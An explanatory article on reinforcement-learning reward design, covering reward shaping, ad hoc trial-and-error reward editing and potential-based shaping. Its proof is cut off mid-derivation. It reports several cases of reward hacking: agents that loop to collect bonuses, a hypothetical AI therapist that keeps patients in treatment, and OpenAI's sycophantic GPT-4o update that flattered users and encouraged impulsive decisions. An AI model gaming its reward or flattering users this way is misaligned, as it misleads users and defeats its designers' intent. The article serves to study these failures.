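# Reward shaping, guidance and intrinsic motivation compared with case-by-case changes to the reward

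## Reward as a goal and reward as a teaching signal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a single number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that lead to more reward. Much of the method's appeal is that people don't have to show the agent the right action, though they still have to choose the reward.

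Designers usually know more than the goal. They may know roughly where a robot should go, or which moves waste time, and they would like the agent to start with that knowledge instead of rediscovering it. Reward shaping supplies it as extra reward, typically for progress. Guidance supplies it through advice, demonstrations or an earlier agent's policy, and leaves the reward unchanged. Intrinsic motivation rewards the agent for novelty, surprise or new information. Designers also commonly work informally. They watch the agent, add bonuses and penalties, change the weights, and train again until the behaviour looks right.

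### The basic scheme

In a simple example, a robot starts at square 0 of a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 5, and the exit is at square 5. Each turn, it moves one square left or right, but moving left from square 0 leaves it where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move.

The square is the state, meaning whatever about the present situation matters for what happens next. Left and right are the actions. Because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the corridor is a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin". The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

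G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the exit takes five moves and earns 0.9⁴, about 0.66. A robot that goes forward, back, and then straight on takes seven moves and earns 0.9⁶, about 0.53. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, which here means always going right. With γ = 1, both robots would earn 1, and so would any other robot that eventually got out. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal in this example, because nothing else makes speed matter.

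The value function gives the return to expect from each state onward under a given policy. For "always go right" the values are 1 at square 4, then 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 going back to square 0. Each value equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state s′, averaged over chance:

v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

Many learning algorithms start with guesses for v and correct them until this equation roughly holds.

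A language model in training fits the same scheme. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or part of a word). The transition is deterministic and appends the token to the text. The reward is 0 until the model ends its response, when the whole answer receives a score, and there is no discounting. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on making this kind of training more stable, also describes a coarser model, in which the entire response is one action and every run lasts a single step. This coarser model has no intermediate states at which to reward partial progress.

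### Why sparse rewards are hard to learn from

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. A robot that tosses a coin for each move needs 30 moves on average to find the exit, and in a corridor 100 moves long it needs 10,100. A wrong move in the corridor sets the robot back only one square. In a harder task, the robot must choose the correct one of two buttons 20 times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. A blind attempt then succeeds about once in a million. Until the first success, every action has earned zero reward, so the robot has no basis for preferring one action to another. Even after a success, a simple learner that updates each state's estimated value from the next state's raises its estimate only for the last state before the goal. Later runs raise the estimates for earlier states, one state at a time.

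For language models the difficulty has a neat formula. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, there is no difference to learn from. When each answer has a chance p of being correct, the probability of such a wasted group, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives it, is

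p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight answers per group and a 1% chance of success for each, 92% of groups are wasted, compared with under 1% of groups at a 50% chance. The same paper derives a bound on the size of the learning step that shrinks with √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success, so the model learns little from very hard prompts even when a group contains a successful answer.

Real problem sets can be this bad. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) describes a pool of 21,630 maths problems that a small vision-language model solved at most once in eight tries. At the start of training, 85–97% of answer groups contained no correct answer. The training reward required a fixed answer format, and the model scored only 3.5% under it on the full problem set. That score measured formatting more than mathematics, so using it to choose hard problems would have selected formatting failures.

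An obvious remedy is to reward near misses. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does this in a task where the model must produce a target sequence. The sparse reward is 1 if the target appears in the output. The denser reward is based on edit distance, roughly the smallest number of changes that would turn the output into the target. Even the sparse version needed a length penalty, because a model could otherwise keep generating text until the target appeared.

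Denser rewards do not always help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained models on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Methods with dense rewards, incentives for diverse answers and better credit assignment all failed to get the models to learn. Adding easier examples to the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm. This is limited evidence about dense rewards in general, because it comes from one synthetic task and they had to write their own versions of several of the methods. It does show that changing the training data can sometimes solve a sparse-reward problem without changing the reward.

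### Two jobs for one number

In standard practice, the same reward function evaluates the agent and guides its behaviour while it learns. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, separates these two roles. Sorg's example is a chess program whose designer wants it to win. The designer could reward it only for winning and punish it for losing, but that feedback is very sparse. It might help to also reward capturing the opponent's queen, even though that isn't the designer's goal. Once the two roles are separate, a designer can ask which training reward produces the best agent by the designer's own measure. Sorg calls this the optimal reward problem.

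In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) credit Sorg with the distinction between using reward to define the task and using it to supply "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. Their own work concerns the first use and gives reason to doubt that it is easy. They assume the designer has a task in mind before choosing any reward, and ask whether a reward can express that task.

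Sometimes no reward can express exactly what the designer wants. Suppose an environment has two states with two actions in each, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that picks the second action in both states. No reward that depends only on the current step makes exactly those three acceptable policies optimal. For all three to be optimal, the second action must be as good as the first in each state, which makes choosing it in both states optimal too. A reward can still rank the three above the fourth if the designer does not mind their earning different returns. The task reward, which is meant to express the designer's goal and is used to judge the finished agent, may therefore fail to capture that goal fully even before anyone adds rewards to guide learning.

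Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook is the standard introduction to reinforcement learning, write that the reward is "not the place to impart to the agent prior knowledge" about how to reach the goal. In their chess example, a program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game. They think such knowledge is better placed in the initial policy or initial value function, "or in influences on these".

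The corridor example shows why it is safer to put guidance in the starting values than in the reward. If the robot starts with the values listed above, it heads right on its first run. If it starts with bad guesses, with high values at the left-hand wall, it lingers there, finds nothing, and lowers its estimates until they no longer mislead it. A bad bonus at the left-hand wall would keep rewarding the robot there indefinitely. However, experience corrects a guess only where the agent gathers experience, and a guess that is too low can keep a robot out of a region it ought to try. The two methods also overlap. As the title of *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) states, one family of added rewards has the same effect as a choice of starting values.

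Researchers also depart from the advice, sometimes with good results. In one of the textbook's own case studies, Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to climb in rising air. A reward based on the height gained over a whole flight, with a large penalty for touching the ground, did not produce learning in flights of realistic length. By trial and error, the researchers found that, of the signals they tried, a reward at every step combining the wind's vertical speed and vertical acceleration worked best. They still judged the glider by the height it gained, so a poor climb would have revealed a reward that taught the wrong behavior.

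Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, makes that kind of separation a rule. Dai compares reinforcement learning to a compiler that takes in a reward function and outputs behaviour. Accurate sparse rewards, such as those for reaching a position or capturing the king, are often easy to write but hard to learn from. Dense rewards give more feedback but are harder to get right. Dai proposes to "separate the definitional concern from the training concern" by first writing a reward that expresses the task faithfully, then adding any further knowledge in a form that shortens training without changing the intended behaviour. Dai has in mind potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score attached to each state, but admits that a helpful score is not generally easy to find.

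### Where outside knowledge can enter

Anything built into a learner that makes it try or prefer some behaviours before the data justify it is a learning bias. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, review the many ways of giving an agent outside help, and their catalogue, together with the language-model work above, suggests five places for a bias:

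- The reward. In one experiment that they describe, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal got extra reward for cycling towards it.
- The starting values or starting policy, as Sutton and Barto recommend.
- The choice of actions. In a robot-soccer experiment the defenders began with two rules: if the ball is far away, move closer, and if it is near, kick it. They did better than a team with no initial advice.
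- The data, the starting point or the prompt. A designer can start a robot near its goal and move the start back as it improves. The language-model counterpart is an easier problem or a partial solution. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, putting half of a reference solution in front of the model raised its accuracy from 7.2% to 34.4%, which turned many hopeless prompts into ones that could teach something.
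- The learning rule, including how large each correction is and how often the agent tries a random action.

Bignold and colleagues count the discount factor, γ, among the settings of the learning rule. It calls for more caution than the other settings because changing it can change which policy is best, whereas a faster learning rate changes how the robot gets to a policy.

### Principled and ad hoc additions

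Principled and careless methods can both change the reward. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) gives the general form of reward shaping as r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is whatever the designer adds. Potential-based shaping, an intrinsic reward for novelty, and an ad hoc penalty for a robot that keeps too close to the wall all fit this formula.

In the corridor example with γ = 0.9, suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every move to the right. At square 4 the robot can leave and collect 1.1, or it can shuttle back and forward forever, collecting the bonus on every second move, for a return of about 0.47. Leaving is better, so the bonus does no harm. If learning is slow and the designer raises the bonus to 0.3, leaving earns 1.3 but shuttling earns about 1.42, so the best policy is never to leave. The best policy changes at a bonus of about 0.27, which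 the designer could not discover by watching the robot at 0.1. Even a bonus of 0.1 is unsafe at γ = 0.99, because shuttling then earns nearly 5 while leaving still earns 1.1.

A designer who has done this calculation knows that the bonus of 0.1 assumes this corridor and this discount factor, and that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Another designer could run identical code without knowing either fact. Here, ad hoc reward editing means adding, removing or reweighting reward terms in response to observed behaviour, without an account of how this changes the best policy. A principled addition comes with such an account, which may be that the best policy does change and the designer accepts the change for a stated reason. Potential-based shaping is the clearest case because it comes with a proof that optimal policies stay optimal.

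This is a working definition, and papers differ in how they use the term. According to *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the original ideas about reward shaping came from experimental psychology and were closer to what is now called curriculum learning, in which an agent meets easier tasks before harder ones. The same paper uses the term only for potential-based additions. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* allows any added term, and notes that early work ignored the possibility that the addition could change the optimal policy. Bignold and colleagues extend shaping to an agent's policy, learning parameters and environment. The word "shaping" in a title is therefore no evidence that a method leaves the goal unchanged.

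## Changing the reward case by case

People design most reward functions iteratively. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, break the process into four steps: write a candidate reward, pick a learning algorithm, train a policy, and, if the policy isn't right, change the reward and start again.

The reward is usually a weighted sum, so the designer can adjust its weights. Knox reproduces one from a 2019 driving paper by Min and colleagues. At every step the car receives (v − 40)/40, where v is its speed in km/h, between 40 and 80. It also receives 0.5 for overtaking, and it loses 0.25 for changing lane and 10 for a collision. A designer who sees the car weaving might double the penalty for changing lane. If the car then stays behind a slow lorry, the designer might increase the reward for overtaking, and keep making such changes until the driving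 looks right.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 had used trial and error on their latest one. The sample is small and comes from two companies and two US universities. Eighteen judged a reward by watching the finished agent, and 15 plotted some measure of performance. When the agent got stuck at a poor level, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings (some did both). Seven had found the agent exploiting a loophole in the reward and closed it.

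*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found the same habit in driving research. It surveyed 19 papers, and eight of the research teams explained how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum and changed the weights or terms by hand until the agent drove acceptably.

### What the driving rewards pay for

Watching the agent is a weak test of a reward, because it covers only the behaviour the agent has found so far. A designer can also compare the returns of two outcomes on paper. In Knox's example, a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress, then crashes and loses 1, for a return of 3. A car that stays parked earns 0, so the agent does better by driving and crashing.

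Knox and colleagues compared a drive that crashes halfway with a car that never moves, using the nine published rewards for which they had enough detail. Seven of the nine gave the drive that crashes the higher return. One of the seven is the reward by Min and colleagues, under which ten steps of driving at top speed offset the penalty for a collision.

The other two passed narrowly. One of them, for crossing intersections, gives 1 for arriving and −10 for a collision, and subtracts a small amount at each step. Ignoring that step penalty, a car that crashes on one trip in eleven scores the same as a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for each reward and converted it into kilometres per collision. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in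 the United States. These figures are rough, because one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game and the calculation ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training.

One reason to keep the collision penalty low is that an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so the reward is distorted only temporarily. The designer has to know the true value to do this, and trial and error doesn't supply it.

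They found no blatant, catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they think this is probably because designers who saw one would have removed it through trial and error. Subtler drawbacks are harder to notice. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, staying in one lane or steering straight. Each is usually sensible but sometimes wrong, for example when a pedestrian steps into the road. Of the eight such papers they studied closely, only one discussed this drawback. In it, Jaritz and colleagues noted that their cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. An extra term like this can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and a designer who looks only at the learning curve will see an improvement. Three years later, *A Review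 of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving research paid too little attention to reward design.

### What hand-built rewards have achieved

Hand-built rewards have nevertheless worked on very hard problems. OpenAI Five used one to learn Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game takes about 20,000 decisions, so a reward for winning arrives very late. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions 2–0.

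*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists about twenty reward terms. Winning earns each player 5, destroying a barracks 6, gaining a unit of gold 0.006, and dying −1. Killing an enemy hero earns −0.6, which partly offsets the excessive reward that a kill already brings through gold and experience.

The team also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Players grow much stronger during a game, so without this scaling, rewards from the late stages would have far outweighed those from the early ones. The scaling also shrinks the other rewards relative to the reward for winning. By minute 45, the barracks reward has fallen from 6 to about 0.6, while a win is still worth 5.

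OpenAI (2018) tested the effect of the added rewards on an earlier bot that played one against one. A version rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and reached a skill rating (TrueSkill) of 70, roughly the level of a semi-professional, while the best bot with added rewards reached 90. This is good evidence that the added rewards saved a great deal of computation in the simpler game. The experiment didn't measure their effect in the five-player system, but Berner and colleagues report that they were important there too.

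Two findings in the same post point the other way. The one-against-one bot had learned "creep blocking", a trick for slowing down its own minor units, with a special reward. Later, a team member left a two-against-two model training over a holiday, and it learned the trick without that reward. The version that beat amateur teams had trained with a bug that heavily penalized reaching level 25. So extra training could replace at least one of the hand-made terms, and a badly wrong term didn't stop the system from playing well.

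OpenAI Five is also an imperfect example of case-by-case editing. The team wrote the reward once, from their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. They modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping, but they say its guarantees "do not apply here". The project supports the use of dense rewards written by people who know the task, but it provides less evidence about repeated patching.

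Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing agent, fits the loop better. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) quotes Sophy's developers on how they changed the reward after watching it race. At first they rewarded progress around the track and penalized leaving it, hitting a wall or losing grip. The agent learned to follow fast opponents, because that earned plenty of progress reward without risking a collision. The developers then added a reward for passing, which helped the agent learn to overtake. Sophy went on to beat champion human players.

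The edit worked because the developers wanted the agent to win races and had noticed that rewarding progress alone didn't reward winning. They could also check the result independently of the reward by looking at who won. However, if a driver gains more reward for passing than it loses for being passed, it can increase its total by dropping back and passing again.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may freely tune an added reward if it stays separate from the task reward. If watching an agent changes the designer's view of what the task is, the designer should also change the task reward to match, but for no other reason. Designers usually use one formula for both purposes, so after many edits nobody can tell which terms define the goal and which were added to help the agent learn.

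### Rewards that fit only one learner

A reward may work only with the algorithm the designer tested. Booth and colleagues call it overfitting when one reward outperforms another in the designer's own test but does worse across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

They tested for it in a small simulated grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating stops its hunger for one step. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. A run lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

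A reward in this world consists of four numbers: one each for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 combinations with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. They trained ten agents per combination, for 2,000 runs each, and added up the true score over all of training. They then changed one setting and repeated the experiment.

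Rewards that did well under one setting mostly did not do well under another. Booth and colleagues compared the rankings of rewards using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. One reward gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 fresh trials, its average total was between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

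They also compared four algorithms, using 107 handwritten rewards. The correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, one reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When they repeated that comparison 30 times, the gap narrowed, as expected for a case picked because it was extreme, but it remained large. For A2C and PPO, another widely used algorithm, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task reward, which gives 1 for each step without hunger.

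The score covers the whole of training, so a low score can mean slow learning rather than a bad final policy. Changing the discount factor can also change the goal, which is a different problem from overfitting. The comparisons between learning rates and between algorithms don't change the goal, but with only 107 rewards, most of the algorithm correlations are too uncertain to distinguish from zero or a weak relationship. All the results also come from one small grid. Overfitting is still a real problem for research, because if someone tunes a reward with algorithm A and then shows that A beats B on it, some of the win may come from the tuning.

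Booth and colleagues then gave 30 participants an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They call the participants experts, but passing a course that covered the subject in depth was enough to qualify, and seven were undergraduates. Participants tried about four rewards on average. All but one added rewards for things other than the task itself, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the task reward alone.

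More than half of the submitted rewards (53%) encoded the wrong task. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward directly, so these errors came from the reward and not from training. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. Overfitting was a less serious finding. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was right in at least the easier layout, 15 (68%) had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a generous test for overfitting because it ignores the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen.

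Most participants made the mistake of ranking the four conditions from worst to best and giving each a matching number, without asking how the numbers would add up over 200 steps. One chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reasonable-looking reward is to stay at the water and never eat. An agent that stays there and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on nearly every step, whereas an agent that walks to the food will sooner or later get thirsty there and lose up to 1 per step on the way back. Only 30% of participants said anything about reward adding up. One of them remarked that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, but gave that condition 0.5 in their own reward.

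### Paying for the means

Drinking matters in Hungry Thirsty only because it makes eating possible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward pays for such a step as though it were worth something in itself. Their example has three states:

- The common state, where the true reward is 0.
- The means, a step on the way to the goal, where the true reward is −1.
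- The end, where the true reward is a large number M.

In the first two states, the agent can move or stay. A move from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε; otherwise the agent stays there. A move from the means always leads to the end, and from the end the agent returns to the common state. The measure of success is the undiscounted average reward per step over a very long time.

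Take M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves waits about 100 steps in the common state, spends one step at the means and one at the end, and starts again. One cycle lasts 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average is 19/102, or about 0.19 per step. The general formula is

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

No policy does better. An agent that reaches the means and stays there earns −1 per step, and no policy does worse.

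Suppose the designer sees the agent making slow progress and adds a bonus b for being at the means. In training, the full cycle then earns (19 + b)/102 per step, and staying at the means earns b − 1 per step.

| Bonus at the means | Cycle, training reward per step | Staying, training reward per step | True reward per step of the best-paid policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.19 |
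| 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1 | −1 |

The switch comes at a bonus of about 1.2, which brings the training reward at the means to about 0.2, or 1% of the reward at the end. A smaller bonus doesn't change the best policy, but once the bonus is just above that point, the policy that is best for the training reward is the worst possible one for the reward without the bonus. As in the corridor example, runs with a smaller bonus show no sign of the switch.

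The bonus seems natural because the means is a promising state. Marklund and colleagues measure this with V*, a value function for average rewards that adds up how far future rewards will exceed or fall short of the best achievable average. With the common state set at 0, the means has a value of about 18.6 and the end about 19.8, so the means is nearly as good as the end even though its own reward is negative. A designer who rewards states for being promising is mixing value into the reward.

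Their theorem covers training rewards that are such a mixture, up to a change of scale and the addition of a constant:

(1 − β)r + βV*

Here r is the true reward and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of mixing. For any minimum β above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the training reward earns −1 under r. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a β of just over 0.06 is enough.

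Marklund and colleagues name two features of the environment that make this possible. First, the agent can't visit the states with high reward often. Second, it can often visit other states that have high value but a reward well below average. A contractor who is paid by the hour for repairing machines, as well as for each repaired machine, is in much the same position. Hungry Thirsty has the second feature and, when the food is far from the water, also has the first to some degree. This would help explain why so many of the participants' rewards worked in the easy layout but failed in the hard one.

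The theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to later work, and they expect that real rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorem also concerns the best policy under the training reward. A learner may not find that policy, but in this example it is easy to find because the agent only has to stop moving.

The problem would remain without a human designer. Developers often learn a reward from people's choices between pieces of behaviour, and people choose partly by where they expect each piece to lead. Marklund and colleagues model people as comparing single moves by both immediate reward and future prospects, and show that a standard method with unlimited data then learns the value function instead of the reward. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck at the means for any M above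 about 1.01.

They point to a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to pass a ladder to get a key and finish the level. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward for being close to success. The game has both features, because the agent can finish the level only once, which ends the game, but can stand on the ladder indefinitely.

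Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In training, it receives a reward when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, an early step in the treatment. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the therapist gets the most reward by keeping every patient at one-minute exercises. The company would notice this and patch the reward, but the therapist could then keep patients at another intermediate step, which would need its own patch.

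### Two cases at OpenAI

Companies that train language models also combine many reward signals and adjust the weight given to each. In two accounts, OpenAI gives its own explanation of how this can go wrong in a product. Neither account includes an experiment that retrains the model without the suspect reward.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

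OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

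Added signals can outweigh a main reward that nobody has changed. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while a user-rating signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the designer adds the rating signal at a weight of 0.5, the totals are 1.25 and 1.15, so the honest answer still scores higher. A second team then adds another signal with the same scores and weight. When they test it alone with the main reward, the honest answer again scores higher. With both signals in place, however, the totals are 1.5 and 1.6, so the flattering answer scores higher, which neither separate test would show.

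OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. The model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. However, none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward favoured. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

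The second case did less harm and is better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, which grew over several models. After GPT‑5.1 came out, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities. One of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of all other responses.

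OpenAI instructed the Nerdy personality to use playful language, which explains part of this. It also examined the reward it had used to train that personality, comparing answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to score answers containing either word higher. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but it unintentionally encouraged these words too.

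OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature words also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the model's own outputs helped spread the habit. Developers reuse such outputs as examples for further training, and a search of the examples used for GPT‑5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

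This made the repair harder than in the corridor example, where removing the bad bonus and training again fixes everything. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT‑5.5 had already started training, and it used the words more than GPT‑5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI eventually added an instruction against the words to its coding tool, Codex. A reward can continue to affect later models after it is removed if one model's outputs help train the next.

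### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do part of the loop by writing reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task, asked it for code to compute an added reward, and then trained an agent using that code. Their main tests were small grid puzzles such as DoorKey, where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal.

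When the model had only one attempt, two kinds of failure recurred. The first was "reward flooding", in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In one DoorKey run, the model gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, solving the puzzle about 5% of the time. The second was misreading the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. These misreadings disappeared when the prompt described the environment fully.

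Wang and colleagues then added a repair loop. They train the agent for 500 episodes, and a program checks the results for warning signs. If the average training reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns that the agent may be collecting bonuses without solving the task. If both the reward and the success rate are below 0.1, it warns that the added reward may be too weak. The language model receives the warning, the results and its old code, and writes a new version. After at most three rounds, full training begins. The success rates below are averages over ten repetitions.

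| Task | No added reward | One attempt | With repair | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey‑8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The results in the first two rows are impressive. In the last two rows, the agents trained without any added reward did best, better even than those trained on rewards that people had written.

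It is less clear that the diagnosis causes the gains. When Wang and colleagues gave the model its results and asked for a better reward without mentioning failure types, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor, so a second try alone doesn't explain the gains. But when they kept a fixed list of common mistakes in the prompt and removed only the specific warnings, success was 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. Most of the benefit on KeyCorridor seems to come from telling the model about common mistakes in advance.

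A stricter comparison gave the same full instructions to models that had one attempt at writing the reward and to models that could repair it. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the warnings were also false alarms. In a small test with three repetitions, switching off the check for bonus collecting raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because the check had prompted the model to rewrite rewards that already worked.

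The repair loop has one advantage over much hand-tuning because it measures success at the task separately from the reward used in training, so it can detect an agent that gets a high reward but rarely succeeds. It can't show that a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it can. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once, which gives it no reason to walk in circles, can give a worse route a higher total reward than the best one.

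## Potential-based reward shaping and its guarantee

The robot that shuttled back and forth for a bonus had a real predecessor. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but "did not punish it for ..." (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point, earning the bonus on one side of each circle and losing nothing on the other.

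Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar failure in robot soccer. The designer wants the robot to score goals and adds a reward for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball then add up until they outweigh the reward for scoring.

In both cases the agent can make some progress, undo it, and collect the same bonus again. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of added reward that prevents this, because undoing the progress takes away the bonus the agent received for making it.

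### A three-square corridor

For example, an agent starts at A in a corridor with squares A, B and Goal. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and reaching Goal earns a task reward of 1 and ends the run. One designer adds a flat bonus of 0.5 for every step from A to B. Another gives each square a potential, Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(Goal) = 0, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′.

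| | Task reward only | With flat bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Step from B back to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Step from B to Goal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Return for finishing | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Return for looping forever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, the looping agent collects 0.5 on every second move, which adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or 2.63, so the best policy is never to finish. With the potential, the step to B adds 0.45 and the step back to A subtracts 0.5 one move later. Discounting reduces that 0.5 to 0.45, so the two cancel. The returns for finishing and for looping are the same as in the task without any added reward.

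### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this works in general. Take any Markov decision process with task reward r, a discount factor below 1, and any bounded function Φ that gives each state a number. Train the agent on

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task itself. A policy is optimal for r′ exactly when it is optimal for r, whatever the transition probabilities are.

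Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the short proof. Add up the shaping terms along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each term as the return does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters s₁, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term. After T steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

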